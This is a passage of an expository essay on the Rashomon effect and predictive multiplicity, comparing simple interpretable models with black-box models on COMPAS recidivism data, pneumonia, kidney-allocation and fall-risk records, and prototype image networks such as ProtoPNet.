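The difficulty of explaining a complex network matters less if a simple model predicts just as well. The statistician Breiman (2001) thought it usually would not, writing that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". But in the same paper he described an effect that Rudin and others later used to argue the opposite.

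### Many good models for the same data

Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. For example, if a formula may use any five of 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

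Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measure the effect. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error on the training data is within a tolerance θ of the lowest:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the error of model f, and f̂ is the best model in the class. A θ of 0.01 allows one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

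ratio = |R(F, θ)| / |F|

Suppose a court has records of 1,000 defendants, with two facts about each (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Defendants | Rearrested | Errors if the rule predicts rearrest | Errors if it predicts none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or older, under three prior arrests | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Under 25, under three prior arrests | 200 | 98 | 102 | 98 |
| 25 or older, three or more prior arrests | 250 | 127 | 123 | 127 |
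| Under 25, three or more prior arrests | 150 | 105 | 45 | 105 |

A rule predicts yes or no for each of the four groups, so there are 16 possible rules. Four of them come within one percentage point of the best:

| Predict rearrest if the defendant | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| has three or more prior arrests | 366 | 36.6% |
| is under 25 or has three or more prior arrests | 370 | 37.0% |
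| is under 25 and has three or more prior arrests | 370 | 37.0% |
| is under 25 | 374 | 37.4% |

The next best rule has an error rate of 42.6%, so the Rashomon ratio is 4/16, or 25%. Two of the four rules use only one fact, and a court that did not want to use age could choose the first without losing accuracy.

### From many good models to a simple one

A large set of good models doesn't have to contain a simple one. Semenova and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. They take a complex class of models and a simple class inside it, such as linear formulas with any weights and point scores with a few whole-number weights. The argument runs as follows:

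1. Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the distance between their predictions is at most δ.
2. The loss changes smoothly, so that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. The simple neighbour is therefore almost as accurate.
3. Pick as many good complex models as possible that are more than 2δ apart. No two of them can share a simple neighbour, since that would put them within 2δ of each other.
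4. There are then at least as many accurate simple models as there are models in this selection, and a larger Rashomon set has room for a larger selection.

A neighbour of a model at the edge of the set may miss the tolerance slightly, by at most Kδ.

The argument depends mainly on the approximation condition in the first step. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, so does the best one, and that neighbour is nearly as accurate however small the set of good models is. The size of the set determines how many simple models we can choose from. Size matters more if the simple models are merely scattered through the complex class. The researchers illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will include a good one with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% are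 good, the sample must contain 5,156 models to reach the same probability.

Ratios in real data are far smaller. The researchers estimated them for decision trees seven questions deep on 38 public datasets, and the ratios they describe as large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one good tree in 10³⁹. The case for a simple model therefore rests on approximation. Random sampling would not find such a tree, so finding one takes an algorithm designed for the task.

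### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. An outcome is noisy if it can differ between people with the same recorded inputs. In the example, 98 of the 200 young defendants with few prior arrests were rearrested, and no rule based on those two facts could separate them from the rest. Rearrest within two years depends partly on events after the prediction, such as whether the person finds a job, and on whether the police catch them. Whether someone falls ill next year may depend on how their genes interact with their diet. Clerical errors add to the noise. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

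They describe four steps that lead from noise to simple models. First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong in a fraction e of cases, the variance of these errors is e(1 − e). If e is 10% and clerks record a random fifth of outcomes the wrong way round, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Higher variance makes a model's performance on the training data a worse guide to its performance on new cases. The researchers' upper bound on the gap between the two includes a term proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance and n is the number of training examples.

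Developers see this gap when they test a model on held-back records, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this process by adding noise to four datasets and using the usual validation procedure to choose the depth of a decision tree. Adding more noise led to shallower trees.

The simpler class has a larger share of good models, because each extra level of questions adds bad trees faster than good ones. The researchers found this pattern across 19 datasets, using trees and linear models. By the earlier argument, this larger share suggests that even simpler models may do as well.

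Noise can also increase the number of good models when the model class stays the same. Suppose that 20 of the 200 young defendants with few arrests had been rearrested, and 230 of the 250 older defendants with many arrests. Changing the prediction for either group would then add at least 160 errors, and only one of the 16 rules would remain within a percentage point of the best. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

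They acknowledge that the link between noise and large sets rests mostly on experiments. The ratio also compares models only with the best in their own class, so a high ratio among small trees doesn't mean that small trees match a deep network, which only the test on held-back records can show. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a hospital group with millions of records can fit a complex model that would badly overfit a clinic's 500 records. The complex model will then do better if the data contain complicated patterns that a simple one misses.

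### Running several algorithms as a test

Calculating the Rashomon set for a realistic mix of models is usually impossible. As an easier check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several different algorithms and seeing whether they score alike. They ran five algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, on each of their 38 datasets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five scored within about five percentage points of one another. But scores were sometimes also similar where the ratio was small, so similar scores are a good reason to look for a simple model but don't prove that one exists.

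*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the check to loan records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The organisers wanted explanations of black boxes because they believed no interpretable model would be accurate enough.

| Model | Test accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
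| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Scores varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. An algorithm then took eight seconds to find a single decision tree with seven end points and an accuracy of about 72%.

The check can show how many good models exist only if the algorithms find different ones. The models here did differ, since scrambling one input, an external risk estimate, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%.

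### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman's evidence for a conflict between accuracy and simplicity came largely from comparing single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees vote on each prediction. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+. He called the conflict the Occam dilemma and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. Three of his ten comparisons show how much the gap varied:

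| Data | Forest error | Single-tree error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Letter recognition | 3.4% | 12.4% |

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that the Rashomon effect and the Occam dilemma generally cannot occur together, because if many different models are good, some of them are likely to be simple.

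She also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. His tree-building program, CART, used rules of thumb to choose its questions, so a good tree may exist even when CART produces a poor one. Current algorithms can search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes. Linear formulas are also restrictive, because they make risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate, while the risk of rearrest falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model can follow that shape because it uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. It can still fit on a sheet of paper.

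Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data.

Breiman's own figures partly support her. On the diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, the single tree's error rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher. On letter recognition, where there is little noise, it was nine points higher. The breast cancer result is less favorable to her, because the tree made twice as many errors as the forest, or three more per hundred patients. A modern tree might have closed that gap, but Breiman's comparison can't show whether it would have.

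### Where the argument fails

The Rashomon set can be tiny if a complicated function determines the outcome without any noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that a trained black box is such a function because it always gives the same output for the same input. A simple model may therefore predict patients' outcomes as well as a network does and still approximate the network poorly. Rudin can thus argue without contradiction that simple models are accurate and that simple explanations of complex models are unreliable.

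Simple models can do well even when the data has little noise. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, the classes are so distinct that almost any method does well.

Raw images and text are harder because the approximation condition may fail. In structured data, a column such as age means the same thing for every patient, but a given pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. Shifting the picture slightly also changes many pixel values without changing the diagnosis. A short rule about individual pixels is therefore unlikely to approximate a network that recognises shapes. Text has a similar problem, since "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia" both contain "pneumonia" but mean opposite things. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that the trees in their experiments may not represent other models well when the data are images.

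Rudin treats image recognition as free of noise, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. That fits finding a visible fracture better than predicting from a scan who will develop cancer within five years. The noisy outcome in cancer prediction favours simple models, but point scores and small trees can't make much use of raw pixels. Developers can instead give a simple model a radiologist's measurements, though it will then lack whatever the radiologist did not measure, or they can constrain a neural network so that people can follow it. Even Rudin and colleagues accept a black box where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

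### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Noise also creates a problem for the person being scored. In the rearrest example, a 22-year-old with one prior arrest is high risk under the age rule and low risk under the prior-arrests rule. The prediction for 450 of the 1,000 defendants depends on which of the four rules is used.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of this. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the court switched to a single other model. Both are 45% in the example. On COMPAS records, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was over 17%. Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error plus the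 tolerance, so the models can disagree more when outcomes are harder to predict.

Models that output probabilities also disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures the share of people whose risk estimate would change by at least 20 percentage points if the model were replaced with one that performs nearly as well. That share was 5.4% for rearrest, 3.6% for mammography data and 1.2% for sleep apnea.

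A much larger medical study, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, compared versions of an English heart-risk score on 3.8 million patients. The versions ranked patients almost equally well, with a C statistic (a measure closely related to AUC) of 0.86 to 0.87. But when one version put women's ten-year risk at 9–10%, another version's estimates for the same women mostly ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. These differences were not all arbitrary, since the biggest cause was whether the model allowed for the fall in heart disease over time. An error in the general level of risk can have little effect on a ranking measure.

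Disagreement can be milder when models must meet further requirements. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used the records of people released from Catalan prisons to build 78 point scores that performed almost equally well. Each score had to keep error rates similar across groups, and no sign of rehabilitation could raise a person's estimated risk. Two scores picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on about 70%. Adding more scores could only lower the 70% figure, and Marx and colleagues searched more exhaustively for disagreement, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

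Black-box models have this problem too, as Breiman's 32 neural network solutions illustrate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Developers can at least measure and report how much the models disagree. In the experiments of *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set of models gave ambiguity estimates close to those from about two million models.

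Averaging the models would reduce the arbitrariness but make the result harder to follow. Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the scores assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single point score, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The same policy would be dangerous in a hospital, where a low score can leave a sick patient untreated.

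## Accuracy comparisons on court and patient records

Work on Rashomon sets suggests that noisy outcomes favour simple models. If so, short formulas should predict rearrest or illness about as well as complex models do. In tests on court records, simple models have generally been about as accurate as complex ones. Results on hospital records are mixed, and two recent studies found that simple models were measurably less accurate.

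### What COMPAS is

Most of the court comparisons involve COMPAS, software from Northpointe, now called Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* traces it to the 1990s and describes its 137 questions, which include whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as rearrest and violent rearrest. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

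The company keeps the exact calculation secret. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, the company named some of the factors, such as education and employment, but withheld the formula, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The guide for practitioners contains an outline of the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reproduce:

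violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is an undisclosed weight. The formula is a weighted sum of five quantities, so COMPAS is not a deep network. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would count as an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. COMPAS is therefore mainly evidence about secrecy, and disclosure would fix most of the problem. Northpointe replies that every agency using the tool already has full access to its logic. Defendants do not have that access, which was part of the complaint in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

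Secrecy also makes it hard to check basic facts about the score. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the same three researchers tried to reconstruct the formula from Florida records. They found that the score did not vary linearly with age, although the equation implies that it should. The company answered that the equation was an informal description for practitioners.

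Even the number of inputs is disputed. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment uses six and that most of the 137 questions concern a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions used for the violence score. The counts may differ partly because an input such as "history of violence" combines several answers.

The number matters because of typing errors. At the error rate of 1% per item used earlier, and if errors on different items are independent, a 130-item form is free of errors with probability 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27, so about 73% of forms contain at least one. Fewer forms have an error that could affect the score if the formula uses fewer items:

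| Items the score uses | Forms with an error in at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 3 | 3% |

The 1% rate is an assumption. Real errors tend to cluster on carelessly completed forms, which would lower these figures, and many errors would not change the defendant's risk band.

### ProPublica's analysis and its critics

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County under Florida's open-records law. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to arrest records by name and date of birth. For the main comparison, they used 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

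| | All | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share rearrested | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 37% | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 61% | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects this conclusion and argues for "predictive parity", meaning that a given score should imply the same chance of rearrest in both groups. The figures in the last row of the table come close to meeting this standard.

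Both sides' figures are correct, and arithmetic links them. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and s the share of rearrested people whom the score flags. Then

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

The false alarm rate equals the odds of rearrest, times the ratio of false to correct high-risk labels, times the share of rearrested defendants who were labeled high-risk. This gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If the last two factors were identical in both groups, the group with the higher rearrest rate would still have a higher false alarm rate. Publishing the risk model's formula would not change this, because the same arithmetic applies to a model simple enough to fit on an index card.

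ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to have a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age band, with the same number of prior offences, level of charge and later record. Rudin objects that this is a post hoc explanation and may not reflect how COMPAS works. Age is correlated with race, and ProPublica's formula divided age into only three bands. If COMPAS treats a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old differently, some of that difference could show up as an effect of race. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues add that they could find this weakness only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

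Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a separate mistake in the data. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested, but kept those who had. This raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake barely changes the false alarm rates, but it makes COMPAS look more useful than it was. On the published data, COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, against 55% for a rule that predicts no rearrest for anyone. With the corrected rearrest rate and the same error rates, COMPAS would be right about 66% of the time and the no-rearrest rule 64%.

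Ranking measures are less sensitive to this problem. ProPublica calculated that the ten-point score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% in the company's own study. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, reported an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation. COMPAS therefore has some predictive value, but a competitor could match it without being very accurate.

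### Short models for the same defendants

The three-rule list mentioned earlier comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which produced it from the Broward County data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
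4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises a special case of the objective given earlier, with errors as the loss and the number of rules as the penalty:

(misclassified training cases / n) + λ × (number of rules)

where n is the number of training cases. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases, which would be at least 73 people in a dataset of 7,214.

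Trying every possible list would take far too long even for a fairly small dataset, but the objective allows shortcuts. Suppose the search has already found a list with an objective value of 0.37, where lower is better. With λ at 0.01, any list of more than 37 rules has a higher value even if it makes no errors. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so later rules can't undo the errors of earlier ones. If the opening rules of a list already push its value above 0.37, the algorithm can discard every list that begins with them. With shortcuts like these, CORELS found a list for the Broward data in under a minute and proved that no other list in its search space had a lower value.

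Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error on these data. The list also makes some obviously odd predictions, such as that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested but a woman of the same age with three prior offences will not. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list in court. They argue that people can criticise such a rule because they can see it.

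Scoring systems, the point scores already mentioned, are another short form, and physicians have written hundreds of them by hand. The algorithm RiskSLIM learns the points from data. It allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10, charges a penalty for every fact that gets any points, and minimises a loss that punishes confident wrong predictions most. For arrest within three years of release from prison it produced this score:

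| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 means a predicted risk of 27%, 1 means 50%, 2 means 73% and 3 means 88%. A 22-year-old with six prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 3 points. If his record is wrong and should show only four arrests, he can work out that his predicted risk falls to 73%. A judge can also see how much weight age has before considering a fact the score omits, such as a place in a treatment programme.

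In the best-known comparison with COMPAS, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. They also trained a logistic regression model, a standard formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The accuracy figures below come from Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), and a later replication.

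| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Volunteers, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with seven inputs | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of prior convictions | 67% |

Equivant objected that the two-input formula had probably been developed and tested on the same sample, which can inflate accuracy. That is a serious concern for a flexible model, but a formula with two inputs can memorise very little about thousands of records. Equivant also pointed out, more persuasively, that nobody had tested the formula outside the original data. A rule that works in one Florida county may fail where police make arrests differently or where most defendants are older.

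### Results from other places

Lin, Jung and colleagues replicated the earlier study in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). On the Broward data, they got similar results, with 64% accuracy for volunteers who received feedback, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for logistic regression. They then repeated the experiment with violent rearrest in Broward, and with records from two other states that used the LSI-R, another commercial risk assessment.

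In Broward, 11% of the defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and logistic regression were both 89% accurate, the same as a rule that always predicts no violent rearrest. Volunteers were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% accurate without it, because they overestimated the risk.

For the other two states, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the eventual reoffenders were in the half of the group that each method rated riskiest. Choosing half at random would find 50% of them. In these tests, the human raters and the formulas had 15 facts about each person.

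| Records | Volunteers | LSI-R | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern state, 29% rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Southwestern state, 9% reincarcerated | 58% | 74% | 80% |

The simple formula beat the commercial tool in both states, though being fitted to local records gave it an advantage. Adding facts such as employment and drug use also improved the formula's ranking of defendants. Age and prior convictions may therefore be enough in Broward partly because the public data there contain little else.

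Rudin cites two studies, one she wrote with Zeng and Ustun and one by Tollenaar and van der Heijden, in which interpretable methods predicted recidivism about as well as standard machine learning across different definitions and crime types. The evidence for simple models on structured court records is therefore fairly consistent, but it doesn't cover networks trained on complete case files, which contain information missing from the structured records.

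### The pneumonia study

In the standard example from medicine, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a black-box neural network far outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77.

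A separate program that learned readable rules from the same data then produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern came from the treatment these patients received, which often included intensive care. The researchers could delete a bad rule, but they had no way to find and remove the same pattern in the network. They also worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients despite its lower accuracy.

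Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that also includes selected pairs of inputs:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two inputs that matter in combination. Software learns both from the data. A doctor can read every curve separately, and adding up their values for one patient gives exactly the model's prediction.

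The method was tested on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs per patient. It was also tested on a much larger set of records, with almost 4,000 inputs per patient, to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive curves with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
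| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did as well as the two black-box models on both tasks, and logistic regression did somewhat worse. The curves also clearly showed the asthma effect, along with similar protective effects for heart disease and chest pain. Doctors could flatten or redraw the asthma curve without retraining the rest of the model.

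Repairing the curve would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, so AUC is a poor guide to which version is safer. Even a readable curve gets repaired only if someone with medical knowledge looks at it and recognises that the pattern is wrong. If asthma is correlated with other inputs, their curves may still contain part of its effect after a doctor flattens the asthma curve.

### Two studies that found a cost

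Hospitals in the United States discard nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors, often because finding a willing recipient takes too long. Coordinators can skip the queue for a hard-to-place kidney, but this is unfair to the patients at the front. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to predict whether one of the first 100 patients in the queue would accept a kidney. They trained the models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574. They scored the models by average penalty, with 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for skipping the queue unnecessarily.

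| Model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard kidney quality index, calibrated | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 0.165 |
| Single decision tree | 78.8% | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 80.1% | 0.140 |
| XGBoost | 81.5% | 0.131 |

XGBoost adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It is 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the single tree, or about 580 more correct predictions on the test kidneys.

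The researchers then combined the tree with 80 rules extracted from the random forest. A rule could decide a case only if the statistical uncertainty around it was too small to change the best action. When the tree and the forest rules conflicted, or neither was certain enough, the case went to XGBoost, which stood in for a human expert. Rules decided 93.5% of cases. The combined system was 80.2% accurate, and its average cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost alone.

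Most of the loss came from a minority of cases. For the 79% of kidneys on which the tree and the forest rules agreed with enough certainty, accuracy was 84.9%, against 85.3% for XGBoost. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% that only one of the two could decide. Sending those cases to XGBoost as well would cut the extra cost from 9.1% to 3.1%, but rules would then decide only 79% of cases. Among kidneys that looked usable but that hospitals had discarded, the combined system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, a difference of 159 kidneys that patients might have received.

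The second study concerns falls at Johns Hopkins hospitals, where nurses score each patient's risk on an 18-item form. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, kept the form and its cut-offs but learned new points for each item. They required that no item lower the risk and that, for example, older age bands never get fewer points than younger ones.

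| Model | AUC, items on the form | AUC, with other patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Current points | 0.86 | |
| New points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The new points closed more than half the gap between the current form and XGBoost. But the models learned to predict risk labels rather than falls, which happened in only 0.9% of about 54,000 admissions. The researchers labelled patients high risk if they had consistently received many intensive preventive measures, such as bed alarms and constant observation, and low risk if they had received very few. They left out nearly 13,000 patients in between, who would have been the hardest to classify, so all the AUCs are probably higher than they would be for all the patients on a ward.

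The new points look less favourable when judged on actual falls. Of the 498 patients who fell, the current form rated 37% as high risk, while the new points, combined with the other patient data, rated 50%. But the new points also rated 24% of the patients who did not fall as high risk, compared with 13% for the current form. Lowering the cut-off on the current form might therefore have achieved much of the same gain. The study doesn't report the corresponding figures for XGBoost, so its higher AUC may not mean that it predicts more falls.

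One of the new point values may be misleading, like the asthma rule. On the current form, a fall in the past six months adds five points, but the new version gives it none. This may mean that nurses do not base their intensive measures on past falls, rather than that past falls are harmless. A ward manager can notice the zero and ask about it, whereas XGBoost had no list of points to check.

### When the gap is small, and how tuning affects it

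Gaps of a few points are easier to judge relative to what is achievable. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Completeness is measured from a naive baseline to the lowest achievable error, and in practice the error of a flexible algorithm stands in for the latter. In the kidney study, the baseline of always predicting early acceptance is right 65.5% of the time. With XGBoost as the best model, logistic regression has a completeness of 64%, the single tree 83% and the combined system 92%. These figures depend heavily on the baseline, and the tree's completeness drops to 64% when measured from the calibrated quality index instead.

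The accuracy gap tends to be close to zero when a few recorded facts carry most of the available information and chance determines much of the rest, as with rearrest. It can be larger when many measurements interact and there are enough records to learn how, which may be true of donor kidneys. But the readmission data had far more inputs than the kidney data, and the additive model with pairwise interactions matched boosted trees there. Pollack and colleagues did not test such a model. Their logistic regression had only five inputs, while the trees could draw on 188 source variables, so its poor result reflects missing information as well as a simple form. Some of the gap they attribute to interpretability may come from their choice of simple models.

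Each result depends on how much work the researchers put into each model. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 in the original pneumonia project and 0.84 in the 2015 paper, a larger difference than any between the models in that paper. Rudin criticises researchers who compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a modern deep network and then attribute the difference to interpretability. The black box can also be the model that gets too little work. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues chose the XGBoost settings after only preliminary exploration, and more careful tuning might have widened its lead. In both hospital studies the black box was a collection of decision trees, so neither shows how a deep network would have performed.

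A fair test would give both kinds of model the same inputs and similar tuning, then use records from a hospital or county not used to train either. Rudin considers even this test unrealistic because it would hold the dataset fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

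## Deep networks for medical images built to be interpretable

Point scores and small decision trees can't make much use of raw pixels, so medical images are the hardest case for Rudin's view that interpretable models are good enough. Her group and several others let a deep network process the pixels but constrain the steps that follow, so that a doctor can check how the model gets from its findings to its prediction. This check is useful only if the labels describe the findings accurately.

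### Comparing an image with learned parts

A prototype network classifies an image by its similarity to parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. Rudin and colleagues give an example of its explanations: a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a typical head of that species and its wing bars look like typical wing bars. The model gets there in four steps:

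1. A deep network turns the image into a feature map, for instance a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 numbers for each cell.
2. Each prototype is also a list of 512 numbers. The model calculates the squared distance d between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity, log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the grid. Software can stretch the grid of similarities over the picture to show where the match is.
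4. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities.

Training adjusts the numbers in each prototype. The procedure then replaces them with those of the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so every prototype has a picture people can look at.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a breast mass has a spiculated margin, with spikes radiating from it, or a circumscribed one, with a clear edge. With invented distances and weights, and ε = 0.0001, the score for "spiculated" might be:

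| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin, example 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Spiculated margin, example 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Circumscribed margin | 4 | 0.22 | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| Total | | | | 2.98 |

If the weights for "circumscribed" are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, that class scores −1.32, and the model gives "spiculated" a probability of 99%. The contributions are the actual terms of the sum, so this part of the explanation is necessarily faithful to the model's calculation. That guarantee doesn't cover the distances, because they come from a deep network that nobody can follow.

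A picture of a matching patch also doesn't show which property matched, such as shape, texture or brightness. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore applies an explanation method to the prototypes, which brings back the post hoc explanations that prototypes were meant to replace.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes. To match some of the best deep models, they had to combine several ProtoPNets, so the reader has several sets of prototypes to check.

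### The Duke model for breast masses

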